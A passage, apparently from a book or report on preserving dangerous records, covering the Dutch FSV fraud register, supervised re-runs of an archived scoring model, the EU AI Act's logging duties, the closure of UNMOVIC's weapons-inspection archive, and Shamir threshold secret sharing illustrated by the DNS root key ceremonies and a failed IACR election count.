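The preserved FSV records can show who was in the register, and usually why. Parliament asked the tax authority to tell everyone in the register the reason they were listed, so the authority's specialists searched the free-text boxes for 3,848 terms. They analysed about 340,000 registrations, finding 79 percent of the reasons automatically and the rest by hand. Only these specialists had access to FSV, and they gave the project team just the fields it needed. But their department develops the authority's risk models and had used lists from FSV. An archive should give this kind of work to people who will have no use for the material afterwards.

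Some reasons could not be recovered. The authority had copied older entries from its previous register, Dagboek PIT, and 17,641 letters initially had that register's name listed as the reason. Further research found a proper reason for only 2,124 of these.

FSV's application log recorded the user's name, the time and the screen they had opened, but not whose entry they were reading. To see if the log held more, staff repeated various actions in a test environment and compared the log before and after each one. It still didn't show whether a user had changed or saved anything. Rerunning a system can show how it responds to an action, but not who took that action in 2017.

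Records provide only part of the evidence needed to judge discrimination. KPMG searched the free text of 263,087 entries and found 799 mentions of nationality, Leijten and colleagues report. This shows how often officials wrote nationality down, but not whether the selection rules would have treated the same tax return differently if someone else had filed it. The authority also had specialists check whether past selections under one anti-fraud project had objective grounds, which could identify returns that the rules should not have selected. But a rule that caught real errors in one group and missed the same errors in another would pass this check, because the specialists reviewed only selected returns. Finding that bias requires running the rule again on returns from both groups.

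### A supervised re-run

The journalists who tested Rotterdam's model had the complete system. A restricted archive should let investigators answer their questions without removing the model from the archive.

The investigators first write down the exact test, for instance whether the invented city's model gives a resident a higher score when only the district changes. Someone independent of both them and the custodian approves it. The custodian then loads copies of the model and code onto a computer with no network connection, in a room where at least two people are always present. They check the files' hashes against the deposited ones to confirm that the files are the ones the city froze.

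Before the test, the testers feed the model some old inputs whose original scores are still in the archive. If the new scores differ, the reconstruction is faulty and any further results would be unreliable. The cause could be as small as a newer version of one software component.

They then run the test on pairs of invented residents who are identical except for their district. A model's output depends only on the data it receives, so the test doesn't need real names. The invented residents should resemble real ones, since a model may produce odd results for implausible records, such as a 19-year-old with grandchildren. A reviewer checks the results and releases only totals, such as the average difference between districts. Afterwards the custodian wipes the computer and files the test plan, the results and the names of those present.

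Re-running the model on real residents would create a new list of scores as dangerous as the old one. Even harmless-looking results are a risk, because someone who collects enough inputs and matching scores can train an imitation of the model. The custodian should therefore limit the total number of runs across all investigations, as well as within each one. Investigators may also learn which facts raise a score, and could use them to pick out likely organisers without the model. If re-runs become routine, the city is in effect using the system again.

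A re-run in twenty years will need more than the weights and code. In September 2020 a parliamentary committee asked the Belastingdienst to stop deleting data from its systems. The authority considered backing them all up, but reading the back-ups would have required a complete, identically configured environment beside the existing one. Restoring them to the live systems would have overwritten current data. An archive should therefore also keep:

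- an image of the whole machine, with the exact versions of its software
- the steps that turned raw records into inputs for the model
- the settings, including the score above which officials took action
- a sample of old inputs with the scores they received
- the results of any investigations of the people scored.

The last two concern real people and need the same protection as the list of scores. Investigators could usually estimate the share of residents with high scores to within about two percentage points from a random sample of only 2,000. But a district with one percent of the population would contribute only about 20 people, too few to say much about that district.

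### What the EU's AI Act will require

The European Union's AI Act will require systems it classes as high-risk to log events automatically. These include AI that public authorities use to decide who is entitled to benefits. The provider, usually the developer, and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. The provider must also keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. The provider must report and investigate any serious incident. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

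These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefit decisions, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Six months is a short time to keep this kind of evidence. Journalists asked about FSV more than six years after the authority started using it. By then, a user who kept logs only for the minimum period would have deleted almost all of them. The ten-year rule only covers documents about a model, so a provider could comply without keeping a model that can be re-run. FSV would probably not count as an AI system, because it was a database that officials searched by hand.

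More detailed records allow a much fuller investigation. If a group of AI agents caused an incident, for example, copies of their messages to one another could show investigators which agent did what. A log like FSV's would show only which screens someone had opened.

### Splitting the invented city's files

The city's next government is the most likely to misuse the files, so moving them to another room in the town hall would achieve little. Suppose the national archive and a court each agree to hold some of the parts.

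| Item | City archive | National archive | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training table | Description of the columns | The column marking past organisers | All the other columns |
| Model weights | Nothing | The whole file | Nothing |
| Code | The whole file | Nothing | Nothing |
| List of scores | Nothing | Scores under random numbers | The key that links numbers to names |
| Log of lookups | The whole log, with names | Nothing | Nothing |
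| Letters to residents | All letters | Nothing | Nothing |

The table and the list are dangerous because of the information they combine. Without the column marking past organisers, the training table doesn't identify any of them, and nobody can use it to train the same model. The column alone contains only yeses and noes. Splitting the files is pointless unless the city deletes the originals, but it can still prove what they contained. Before deleting them, it rejoins the parts in a test and checks that the result has the same hash as the original. A court can repeat that check decades later.

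The log has to keep its names, because replacing them with the list's random numbers would let a reader use the letters to decode many of those numbers.

When a resident asks whether the model flagged her, the court looks up her number, the national archive gives the score for that number, and the city supplies her lines of the log and her letter. This is slower than a single search, but no office has to open the whole list with names attached. If the new city government demands the two hundred highest scores, the national archive can produce only two hundred numbers, which can't be matched to residents without the court's key.

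The new government has the code in its archive and fresh data on every resident, so it would need only the weights file to score everyone again. Splitting that file in two would help only if the government could not get both halves, and encrypting it would help only if the government could not get the key.

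## Storing the collection and setting how long it stays closed

The invented city has split its most dangerous files among three offices, and each office must now store its part and decide when outsiders may read it. The United Nations faced the same two tasks when it closed its weapons inspection program for Iraq. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) began searching Iraq for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles in 1991, and the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) replaced it in December 1999. Their files describe how Iraq made its weapons and are important evidence on whether it still had any when the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003.

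The Security Council ended UNMOVIC's mandate on 29 June 2007, and the commission closed on 29 February 2008. The Council wanted "strict control" over any information that could help others build weapons of mass destruction, and over whatever governments had told the inspectors in confidence.

### What the inspectors left behind

The United Nations' *Informe final de la Comisión de las Naciones Unidas de Vigilancia, Verificación* (2008), the Spanish edition of the Secretary-General's final report, describes more than 1,200 boxes containing some 8,500 folders, which take up about 1,000 linear feet of shelving. The average folder is therefore up to 3.6 centimetres thick, enough for a few hundred sheets.

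The papers are sensitive for different reasons. Security Council Report's *Iraq (UNMOVIC)* (2008) lists Iraq's declarations, purchasing records and inspection reports, intelligence and overhead images from governments, and the names of people, companies and countries that had supplied Iraq. A production record could help someone make a weapon. An overhead image is more likely to show how well a government could see Iraq from above, and releasing a supplier's name might mainly embarrass the supplier.

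UNMOVIC also had objects, including missile engines, according to the Arms Control Association. In August 2007 some of its material caused what Security Council Report's *Iraq (UNMOVIC)* (2007) describes as an apparently false alarm about hazardous chemicals on UN premises. Engines and samples don't belong in an archive of paper and drives, so a custodian should list and remove them before packing begins. The Security Council asked the UN to give Iraq any harmless property and to consult the original seller or donor about the rest.

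In October 2007 the UN had still not decided whether to destroy part of the archive. Staff did destroy duplicates, which left fewer copies to guard. Destroying duplicates is sensible if someone compares the copies first, because one copy of an Iraqi declaration may have an inspector's doubts written in the margin, and those notes are evidence. The custodian should also keep one complete back-up in another building, in case of fire, and guard it as strictly as the original.

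Sealing the archive made a complete set of instructions harder to get, but the UN could seal only the material it had. At the UN Security Council's *5710th meeting* (2007), UNMOVIC's acting head, Demetrius Perricos, said he could not assure members that the commission held every production manual and blueprint, or that none remained with individual Iraqis. The people who had done the work also remembered much of the know-how.

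### Boxes, drives and the catalogue

The UN keeps the archive's electronic files on storage devices that are not connected to any network, so a thief can't reach them over the internet. To deter staff and visitors, cameras film the store and a log records who has had access. The footage can also be used to check the log, provided that the store's guards can't erase the footage. An entry log has a gap similar to the Dutch fraud register's, because it shows that an official spent an hour in the room but not what he read. The custodian should therefore also record the number of every folder taken off the shelf.

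Keeping drives off the network makes them harder to maintain, because they aren't backed up automatically and staff get no alert when one starts to fail. If we assume each drive lasts ten years, staff would have to replace the whole set five times between 2008 and 2068. Each time, they would have to copy the files, check the hashes and destroy the old drives, and someone could lose or steal a set.

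The UN's ordinary rules, *Information sensitivity, classification and handling* (2007), require offices to print any classified information they receive electronically and lock the paper away. People can still read paper in sixty years without a special machine. This works for letters and reports, but nobody could run a large AI model from a printout of its weights, so a custodian of models has to keep replacing the drives that store them.

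The catalogue describes the collection folder by folder. With about seven folders to a box, staff can fetch one without opening the other six. A catalogue of single pages would be more precise, but for a weapons programme it would come close to being a guide to the contents. However, when whole folders are graded, one dangerous page can give several hundred harmless ones the higher grade. The UN's ordinary rules partly address this problem by having whoever classifies a document note, where practicable, when only a small part of it is sensitive. A slip at the front of each folder could likewise list the pages that justify its grade, so that a reviewer decades later wouldn't have to read everything.

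The public also has to know that a sealed collection exists, or nobody can ask for it. Draft guidance from the International Council on Archives (2014) recommends giving people general information about an archive free of charge, including its access policy. Public catalogues of open collections can be much more detailed. The UN Archives' online catalogue, for example, describes records down to the folder title, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Titles from a weapons programme may reveal too much, so a sealed collection needs a second, less detailed catalogue for the public, which should also state when the closure period ends and where to send a request. The working catalogue, with full titles, grades and shelf numbers, should be kept in the store.

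Readers in 2068 will also need help understanding the files. Nearly all of UNMOVIC's staff left on the day it closed, and only three support staff stayed for another three months. The Secretary-General's final report suggested that the world would benefit from practical ways to preserve the inspectors' expertise. A custodian can preserve a little of that expertise with little effort by asking departing experts to write a guide to the abbreviations, site names and known errors.

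The UN had set aside an estimated $12 million for the whole liquidation of UNMOVIC, not just its archive. The Council asked for any unspent money to go to Iraq's development fund, so it would not be kept to pay for sixty years of storage. A custodian who budgets only for moving the collection into storage will have to find money for guards and new drives every year after that.

Even a well-guarded store may have to move. UN Archives closed its reading room on 1 June 2026 to prepare for a new location, and doesn't expect to reopen it before 2028. Its announcement doesn't mention the sealed UNMOVIC store. If those boxes are ever moved, movers will handle them away from the store's cameras for a time, and that year could be one of the few that account for most of the risk of a leak. Staff should put a numbered seal on every box and check the numbers when the boxes leave and when they arrive.

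### Thirty years, sixty years and the power to object

The UN graded UNMOVIC's files "confidential" or "strictly confidential". The UN Security Council's *Letter dated 21 November 2007 from the President of the Security Council* (2007) suggested closing confidential files for 30 years and strictly confidential files for 60. The final report proposed counting both periods from 1 March 2008, the day after UNMOVIC closed, so they would end in 2038 and 2068.

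A single starting date is easy to administer, but it keeps the oldest papers closed the longest. A confidential inspection report from 1991 would be 47 years old before anyone considered opening it, and a strictly confidential one would be 77. Under the UN's ordinary rules, how long a record stays closed depends on its age.

| | Ordinary UN records | UNMOVIC's archive, as proposed |
|---|---|---|
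| Confidential | Open automatically when 20 years old | Closed until 2038, then a review every five years |
| Strictly confidential | Review of each item at 20 years, then every five years | Closed until 2068, then a review every five years |
| Confidential report from 1991 | Open in 2011 | Closed until at least 2038 |
| Who can open a record after review | The Secretary-General or an authorised official | The Secretary-General recommends it, and the Security Council can object |

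The biggest difference is that none of UNMOVIC's sealed files open automatically. When the closure period ends, the Secretary-General reviews them, consulting any government that supplied information in confidence, and may then recommend to the Security Council that they be released. The Council decides by a non-objection procedure, in which a proposal takes effect unless a member objects before a deadline. This spares the Council a debate on every folder, but it normally lets any of the fifteen members stop a release, including the ten that have no veto in an ordinary vote. A member might well object to opening papers that name one of its own companies as a supplier to Iraq's weapons programme.

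Early access to sealed material, before its closure period ends, goes through the same procedure. The Council proposed an ad hoc committee of three people to review each request and make a recommendation. The final report provided for a standing committee instead, with a senior official from each of three UN departments: disarmament, legal affairs and political affairs. The Council supported early access only for governments and relevant international organisations, so a historian or an Iraqi victim would have to persuade one of them to apply.

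Governments and organisations may have practical reasons to ask for access. The Council named the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and the UN Environment Programme as possible applicants. UNMOVIC had already given Iraq extensive information to help it declare its old chemical programme to the OPCW. Perricos reported that people had broken into the sealed bunkers at Muthanna, Iraq's main chemical weapons plant, where munitions remained. Anyone who has to clean up such a site will need to know before 2038 what the inspectors saw there.

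Special rules that the UN issues for a particular collection override its ordinary rules, and in mid-2009 it issued such rules for UNMOVIC's records and archives. The United Nations' *Index to administrative issuances* (2010) lists them as bulletin ST/SGB/2009/12, and an online catalogue entry (United Nations, 2009) marks the bulletin as active. The 30- and 60-year periods come from the earlier letter and report, so an applicant should check them against the bulletin, which takes precedence if it differs. The UN can also rewrite such rules. In 2007 it issued a bulletin on the records of its Compensation Commission, which handled claims over Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, and in 2019 it issued another on the same records (United Nations, 2019).

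### A public account beside the sealed files

UNMOVIC put a detailed history of Iraq's weapons programmes on its website two days before the Council ended its mandate. The public could read this compendium at once, while the files behind it stayed closed.

Perricos told the Council that UNMOVIC had removed material on two principles, and that the same principles would govern how the archive was classified. The first covered information about technology, research and production that could help someone develop weapons of mass destruction or the means to deliver them. The second covered the confidential names of individuals, countries, and foreign companies, institutions and banks.

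UNMOVIC cut or generalized technical passages that were too revealing. The main text includes what Iraq declared, while the inspectors' comments and judgments appear in italics in separate boxes. This is a good design for any disputed history because readers can tell a government's claims from the inspectors' assessments. They can't check either against the originals, since most of the documents cited are not public. The references are still worth printing because a government that wants early access can name the document it needs, and historians can check whether the compendium described the documents fairly once the files open.

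The first principle is easy to defend, but the second combines two reasons for secrecy. An Iraqi scientist whose name became public might face revenge, or an offer from another weapons programme. A bank that handled the payments mostly faces embarrassment, and an account of wrongdoing ought to name it. The UN's best argument for leaving out such names is that governments supplied much of the information in confidence and might tell the next inspectors less if the UN broke its promise. That reason no longer applies once the government concerned agrees to release the name. An editor should therefore record why each passage was removed, so that a reviewer can later restore a bank's name without restoring a production method.

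UNMOVIC was editing an account of another party's conduct, but a custodian editing an account of its own conduct has a motive to cut too much. It needs an outsider to compare the original with the edited version, as the IAEA's expert did with the Swiss placeholders. Cutting too little can't be undone, and a passage that is vague enough today may reveal more to a later reader whose software can combine it with thousands of other documents. If the editor is unsure about a technical detail, it is safer to leave it out now and add it in a later edition.

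### What should set the period

Thirty and sixty are round numbers, and the Council gives no reason for them in its letter. A custodian can choose better periods by asking what each one is supposed to protect.

If the closure period is meant to protect people, it should last about as long as they could live. A technician who was 25 in 1991 would be 72 when the confidential files come up for review in 2038, and 102 when the strictly confidential ones do in 2068. Sixty years from 2008 is a reasonable period for names, but thirty is too short for anyone who was young at the time. Archives rarely know when everyone in their files has died, so they have to assume a maximum age. Even after the people named have died, a list of supposed traitors may endanger their children.

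A dangerous technique still works after the people who used it have died, so no number of years makes it safe. There is less reason to seal it once anyone can find it elsewhere or a good defence exists. The UN's ordinary rules let an official name an event that will open a document, but the event has to happen within the first 20 years. A custodian of weapon designs needs a rule that keeps the file closed until the event has happened, however long that takes.

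Time limits for prosecution are a better guide to how long to keep files than a reason to close them, though they are often treated as the latter. If victims can sue for fifteen years, the evidence has to survive at least that long, and the courts need access throughout. Many countries have no time limit for war crimes or crimes against humanity. After an inquiry uncovered bribery in the Oil-for-Food Programme, through which Iraq sold oil to pay for humanitarian supplies, the UN issued rules on the inquiry's files to help governments that were still investigating (UN News, *UN releases rules on Oil-for-Food inquiry documents to help States still investigating*). A long closure without early access would have defeated that purpose. Keeping files from the general public for a while can still be justified, for example to avoid warning a suspect.

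Fixed closure periods work worst where tools improve quickly. Suppose the effort needed to turn an incomplete file into something harmful halves every four years. Over thirty years, it would fall to about 1/180 of its original level. If it halved every two years, it would fall to about 1/33,000. Both rates are invented, but an official choosing a period in 2008 could not have known which was closer to the truth, and the two forecasts differ by a factor of 180.

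Better tools first make a file more dangerous by letting more people use it, but later they may make it nearly worthless to a thief by producing the same knowledge without it. A thirty-year closure period could therefore end when the file is at its most dangerous, or long after it has stopped mattering. Under the Council's plan, regular reviews begin only after the closure period ends, so for thirty years nobody is required to check whether the grades are still right. A custodian should start the reviews in the first few years and treat the closure period as a minimum that a review can extend.

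### Periods for the invented city

The city's periods all run from the day it froze the system.

| Item | Closure period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training table | 100 years | It marks past organisers |
| List of scores | 100 years | It ranks every resident, including children |
| Log of lookups | 100 years | It names residents whom officials watched |
| Letters to residents | 100 years | They give names and addresses |
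| Model weights | At least 30 years, then closed until a reviewer agrees to open them | They can score people who aren't born yet |
| Code | 10 years | It names nobody, and its methods will probably be outdated or widely known |

A closure period of 100 years is long enough for almost everyone on the list to have died. The city may destroy the list sooner. In the middle case of the earlier leak calculation, it should destroy its files after 20 years, and if it does, no outsider will ever have seen the whole list. A resident should still be able to ask about her own score while the list is closed.

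It's harder to judge how long the weights should stay closed. A list of names becomes less dangerous as the people on it die, but a model scores whoever lives in the city when someone runs it. Its predictions will probably get worse as the city changes, but it's hard to say how fast. The thirty-year period is therefore a guess, so the file doesn't open automatically when it ends.

Closing the code for ten years is the most debatable choice. The next city government already has the code, so the closure only helps prevent other cities from copying it. Residents have a strong interest in knowing what the designers chose to measure, so five years might be better if no other city seems likely to build such a system.

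The city can also publish an account of the system right away. Following UNMOVIC's first principle, it would describe the measurements and settings that another city could copy only in general terms, such as "records of past attendance at public meetings". It would remove residents' names but, unlike the UN, keep the names of the company that built the model and the officials who approved it. It could report how many people the model scored, how many letters the city sent and how often the predictions were wrong. It should leave out very small totals, because a table showing one high-scoring resident over 90 in a district would identify them to the neighbours.

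The city could write all these closure periods into a local law, but the next government could repeal it. The city therefore cannot guarantee the period for the code, the log and the letters, which stay in its own archive. The other items stay closed as long as the national archive and the court refuse to hand over their parts.

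## Dividing the keys among several holders

The invented city depends on the national archive to keep its model weights out of use. Encryption can reduce this dependence, as long as the archive can't decrypt the file alone.

In the usual design, a computer with no network connection generates a random key and encrypts the files with it. It then divides the key into pieces, called shares, for several holders and erases the original. The custodian can keep copies of the encrypted files in several buildings, because a thief who takes one can't read it. The copies are necessary because dividing the key doesn't stop anyone from deleting the files. The Swiss government could still have destroyed the Tinner papers even if other people had held the keys.

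Cutting the key into pieces would be a poor way to divide it. A typical modern key is a string of 256 bits, each a 0 or 1. If four holders each had 64 bits, any three who conspired would have to guess only the remaining 64, which a well-funded attacker could do. If one holder lost a piece, the other three would have to guess it in the same way to regain access.

A threshold scheme divides a key among n holders so that any k of them can rebuild it but fewer than k cannot. Shamir (1979) described the best-known one in *How to Share a Secret*.

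### Shamir's scheme with small numbers

The scheme relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line and three points determine a parabola, as long as no point is directly above another. If the secret is the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, anyone with three points on the parabola can find it, but two points are not enough because many parabolas pass through them.

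Suppose the secret is 11 and any three of five holders should be able to rebuild it. The dealer, meaning the person or computer that divides the key, picks two more numbers at random, say 3 and 5, and forms

f(x) = 11 + 3x + 5x²

The dealer works modulo 17, keeping only the remainder after division by 17. For holder 1, f(1) = 19, so the share is 2.

| Holder (x) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
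| f(x) | 19 | 37 | 65 | 103 | 151 |
| Share (remainder) | 2 | 3 | 14 | 1 | 15 |

To rebuild the secret, three holders multiply their shares by fixed numbers and add the results. The multipliers depend only on which holders are present. When holders 1, 2 and 3 meet, holder 1's multiplier is (2 × 3) ÷ ((2 − 1) × (3 − 1)) = 3, and the same rule gives −3 and 1 for the other two:

3·2 − 3·3 + 14 = 11

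Holders 3, 4 and 5 have different multipliers but get the same answer. Their sum is 10·14 − 15·1 + 6·15 = 215, which leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 17.

Suppose that only holders 1 and 2 conspire. They know that the secret is 3·2 − 3·3 plus holder 3's share, or holder 3's share minus 3. But that share could be any number from 0 to 16, and each gives a different secret. If it were 3, for example, the secret would be 0, and the curve 11x + 8x² would fit both their shares. All seventeen secrets are as likely as they were before the two compared shares. A real key has vastly more possible values, but the same argument applies, and a faster computer doesn't help because the argument rests only on counting the possibilities.

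The argument fails if the dealer's numbers aren't random, as Schneier (1992) warns in *Sharing Secrets Among Friends*. If faulty software chose only numbers from 0 to 5, just two curves would fit the shares of holders 1 and 2, so the two holders would know that the secret was either 1 or 11.

Shamir's method works only on data, so boxes of paper still need locks. Shamir begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that any six of them can open but five cannot. They need 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys, because every group of five must lack the key to at least one lock. The numbers are manageable for smaller groups. For example, a store that any two of three people can open needs three locks, with two keys for each person.

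### Choosing k and n

A custodian can lose the archive if too many shares disappear, or expose it if too many holders are corrupt. In the table, each holder is assumed to have a 10 percent chance of losing a share and a 5 percent chance of being corrupt, independent of the other holders.

| Scheme | Chance that the archive is lost | Chance that the key is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| One holder with the whole key | 10% | 5% |
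| 3-of-3 | 27% | 0.01% |
| 2-of-3 | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 5-of-7 | 2.6% | 0.0006% |

With 2-of-3, for example, the archive is lost if two or all three holders lose their shares, so the chance is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

Requiring every holder to take part protects well against corruption, but it makes losing the archive nearly three times as likely as with a single holder. The 3-of-5 scheme beats 2-of-3 on both measures, but it requires two more reliable people. Both follow Shamir's suggestion of making n equal to 2k − 1, so that the archive can still be opened after k − 1 shares are lost. The choice of scheme also determines how many holders it takes to block a legitimate request. In a 3-of-5 scheme, three holders can keep the archive shut by refusing to take part.

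The table models loss as a single event, but holders can lose their shares at any time during a sixty-year closure. Checking the shares every year therefore protects the archive more than a better choice of k and n. If each holder has a 2 percent chance of losing a share in any one year and nobody checks for sixty years, a 3-of-5 scheme has about an 84 percent chance of failing. If somebody checks every year and replaces missing shares, the scheme fails only if at least three holders lose their shares in the same year, which has about a 0.5 percent chance of happening over the sixty years.

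### When holders aren't independent

All these figures are too optimistic if one event can affect several holders. Suppose three of the five work for the same ministry, and there is a 5 percent chance that a minister orders them to hand over their shares. The risk of exposure is then at least 5 percent instead of 0.1 percent, about the same as with a single holder. A court order could have the same effect on holders who work for different employers in one country. Several holders can also lose their shares at once, for example if everyone uses memory sticks from the same batch and the whole batch fails.

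No employer, country or building should have more than k − 1 shares, because it could then rebuild the key alone. Nor should any have more than n − k, because losing its shares would leave too few to rebuild the key. In a 3-of-5 scheme, both limits are two shares. In a 2-of-3 scheme, both are one, so three holders in the same country would exceed them. A 5-of-7 scheme can tolerate four dishonest holders in one country but only two missing ones, so its limit is two.

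### The keys to the internet's root

The internet's domain name system translates names, such as website names, into numerical addresses. Computers use a root key at the top of the system to check that its answers are genuine. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the system, manages this key through its IANA service (ICANN, 2026).

The root operators use one threshold for ordinary work and a higher one for disasters. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), three of seven officers must take part before anyone can use the root key. Each officer carries a key to a safe-deposit box, which contains a card that helps to activate the machine holding the root key. If both machines at a site fail, five of seven recovery share holders, a separate group, can bring cards that unlock the encrypted backups. None of these people may belong to the organisations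 that run the root.

Each of the two sites has seven officers. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* names all 14 officers, the seven recovery share holders and 12 people in reserve. Three of the recovery share holders have served since 2010. Another, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky, died in 2021. The remaining six were still enough to recover the key, and his successor took over in 2022.

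Two of the seven recovery share holders live in the United States, and the other five each live in a different country. The rule above allows no more than two in one country, because if those two were unavailable, all five of the others would be needed. The arrangement also depends on American visa policy. Holders must keep their travel documents valid, including a US visa if they need one, so a change in that policy could affect all the foreign holders at once.

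The officers meet at key ceremonies, scripted sessions that the public can watch. At IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60* (2026), held in California on 11 February, they approved the keys for the next quarter and introduced a new backup machine. IANA had kept the following day free in case something went wrong. It also calls more than three officers to each ceremony because flights can be late, according to its *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*.

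In 2026 the operators changed the root key itself. Verisign's *2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* explains that they had generated a replacement in 2023 but abandoned it because the manufacturer of the machines protecting it was ending support for them. They switched to another manufacturer's machines and generated a new key in 2024. The system began using it on 11 October 2026. Four days later ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned, although it was looking into reports that some systems had been affected, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). The operators plan to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

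An archive can copy the ceremonies, but it can't treat old keys the way the root's operators do. The root key is used only for signing, so the operators could replace it if they lost it, though with a lot of disruption. Their policy requires them to destroy a key once they have replaced it. An archive that destroys its only key loses everything encrypted with it. Changing the key also protects an archive less, because a thief who copied the encrypted files before the change can still open them if he ever gets the old key.

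### An election that nobody could count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a society of academic cryptographers, elects its officers with an online voting system called Helios. In 2025 three trustees each held part of the key material, and the system needed all three to decrypt the result. This prevented any two trustees from secretly decrypting individual votes. According to the IACR's announcement, which Gutmann (2025) reproduces in *When your security is too secure*, one trustee accidentally and irretrievably lost his private key. Nobody could decrypt the votes, so the association had to hold the election again.

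DIGIT reports that the IACR then adopted a 2-of-3 rule and promised its trustees a clearer written procedure. Another cryptographer replaced the trustee who had lost his key. Under the assumptions in the table, the new rule cuts the risk of loss from 27 to 2.8 percent but raises the risk of exposure from 0.01 to 0.7 percent. That is a sensible tradeoff for an election, where the IACR could ask its members to vote again. An archive has even more reason to accept it, because a city that lost its key couldn't recreate a record of what its officials had done.

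The written procedure may matter as much as the new threshold. More than a year before the failed count, Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira (2024) warned that trustees rarely understand their responsibilities clearly. If experts in cryptography can lose a key, so can a retired judge who received a share twelve years ago and has since moved. Each holder should have a page of plain instructions explaining what the share is for, where to keep it and whom to call if it goes missing.

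### Replacing holders and checking their shares

Over sixty years, every human holder will retire or die. Shamir's scheme can add a holder without changing the other holders' shares. In the small example, holder 6 would get f(6) = 209, which leaves a remainder of 5. Removing a holder is harder because they may keep a copy of their share.

To solve this, the dealer replaces everyone's shares without changing the secret, using a new curve that also gives 11 at x = 0, such as 11 + 8x + 2x². The new shares are 4, 1, 2, 7 and 16, and the first three still give 3·4 − 3·1 + 2 = 11. But a thief who has the old shares of holders 1 and 2 and the new share of holder 3 gets 3·2 − 3·3 + 2 = −1, which is 16 modulo 17, and he learns nothing about the secret from it.

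The holders can replace their shares without rebuilding the key. They generate shares of a random curve whose value at x = 0 is zero, and each holder adds one of these shares to their old one. Here the curve is 5x − 3x², so holder 1 adds 2 to the old share of 2 and gets 4. If three former holders kept their old shares, they could still rebuild the key years later, so every holder should destroy the old share in front of a witness.

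A share can also be wrong from the start, or a holder may lie about it. If holder 3 says 15 instead of 14, the three holders get 12 as the key, and nothing in the arithmetic shows that it is wrong. The files won't open, but the honest holders can't tell whose share was at fault. Holder 3, who knows the size of the lie, can work out the real key.

adithyabhatkajake's *Shamir Secret Sharing*, a researcher's set of notes, lists methods that let holders check their shares. In one by Paul Feldman, the dealer publishes disguised versions of the numbers in f(x). For the small example these could be 64¹¹, 64³ and 64⁵ modulo 103, which are 14, 9 and 93. Holder 1 multiplies the three together and gets 79, again modulo 103. She then calculates 64² because her share is 2, and also gets 79, so the share is correct. Any other share would have given a different result.

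With numbers this small, anyone could discover the secret by trying all seventeen possibilities. With numbers of realistic size, an outsider would have to solve a mathematical problem that is too hard for today's computers but not for a large quantum computer. Publishing Feldman's numbers would therefore remove one of the main advantages of Shamir's scheme, that better computers don't weaken it. A similar method by Torben Pedersen hides the secret no matter how powerful the attacker's computer is, so it suits a long-term archive better. Shoup (2025) offers a simple way to encrypt and verify shares for groups of up to about 13 holders, more than most archives need.

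A check on paper doesn't prove that the holders could open the archive in an emergency. IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* requires recovery share holders to show every year that they still have their cards, and to travel every five years to a ceremony where staff test or update the cards. In an emergency, they may have to attend a ceremony within 48 to 72 hours of the announcement.

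Regular practice also reveals small mistakes before they matter. In LACNIC's *DNS Root Key Signing*, an officer two years into the role reports attending their first ceremony with no exceptions to the script. Even frequent practice doesn't prevent every mistake. ICANN (2024) disclosed that auditors had found four exceptions in its root key operations, the first in many years, and said it had fixed them.

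Every five years, the holders could rehearse by rebuilding the real key on a computer that has never been online, using it to decrypt a harmless test file, and then erasing the key. They would then replace their shares, in case somebody had copied one on the way to the rehearsal. The archive also needs to stagger retirements so that new holders can learn from experienced ones. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* allows at most one officer to retire for length of service at each regular ceremony.

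The cards will become obsolete, as the root's abandoned machines did. A 256-bit share is short enough to print as 64 characters, so holders can keep it on paper instead. But someone could easily photograph the paper without leaving a trace, so each sheet should be kept in a numbered, sealed envelope that someone inspects every year.

### Whether the encryption will last sixty years

IANA expects to use each root key for about five years, and chose a type and length of key that should resist attack for that long. An archive needs its encryption to hold for about 60 years, and no modern public cipher has lasted that long yet. The US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard in 1977, and in 1998 a purpose-built machine broke it in less than three days. Its successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), dates from 2001.

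Quantum computers threaten some kinds of encryption much more than others. A large enough one could break RSA, the method behind the root key, and other common methods that let strangers exchange secrets without first sharing a key. Against AES with a 256-bit key, the best known quantum attack would still need roughly 2¹²⁸ steps, which would take about ten trillion years at a billion billion steps a second.

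The archive's files are therefore probably safe from known quantum attacks if the custodian encrypts them with 256-bit AES. The weak point is more likely to be how the shares reach their holders. If the custodian emails the shares under RSA encryption, an eavesdropper can store the messages until a quantum computer can decrypt them. Handing the shares over in person avoids this, as does using the encryption methods that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standardised in 2024 to resist quantum computers, although researchers have had much less time to test those methods.

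Nobody can rule out a new mathematical attack on AES. The custodian can re-encrypt the files when a cipher begins to look weak, but this doesn't protect copies that thieves have already taken.

A small file doesn't need a cipher. The custodian can apply Shamir's scheme to the file itself, cutting it into short blocks and splitting each block into shares. Each holder's share is then about as large as the original file. That is impractical for a large AI model, but a table of 400,000 residents takes up perhaps 20 megabytes. There would be no encrypted copy for a thief to steal and keep until somebody broke the cipher, and fewer than k shares would never reveal anything about the contents.

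### Once the key is rebuilt

When enough holders combine their shares, the whole key exists on one computer. Whoever controls that computer can copy the key and later open the files without the holders, even if new shares are issued. Shamir describes a device that rebuilds a key for a single use and then destroys it, but the holders have to trust that the device does so.

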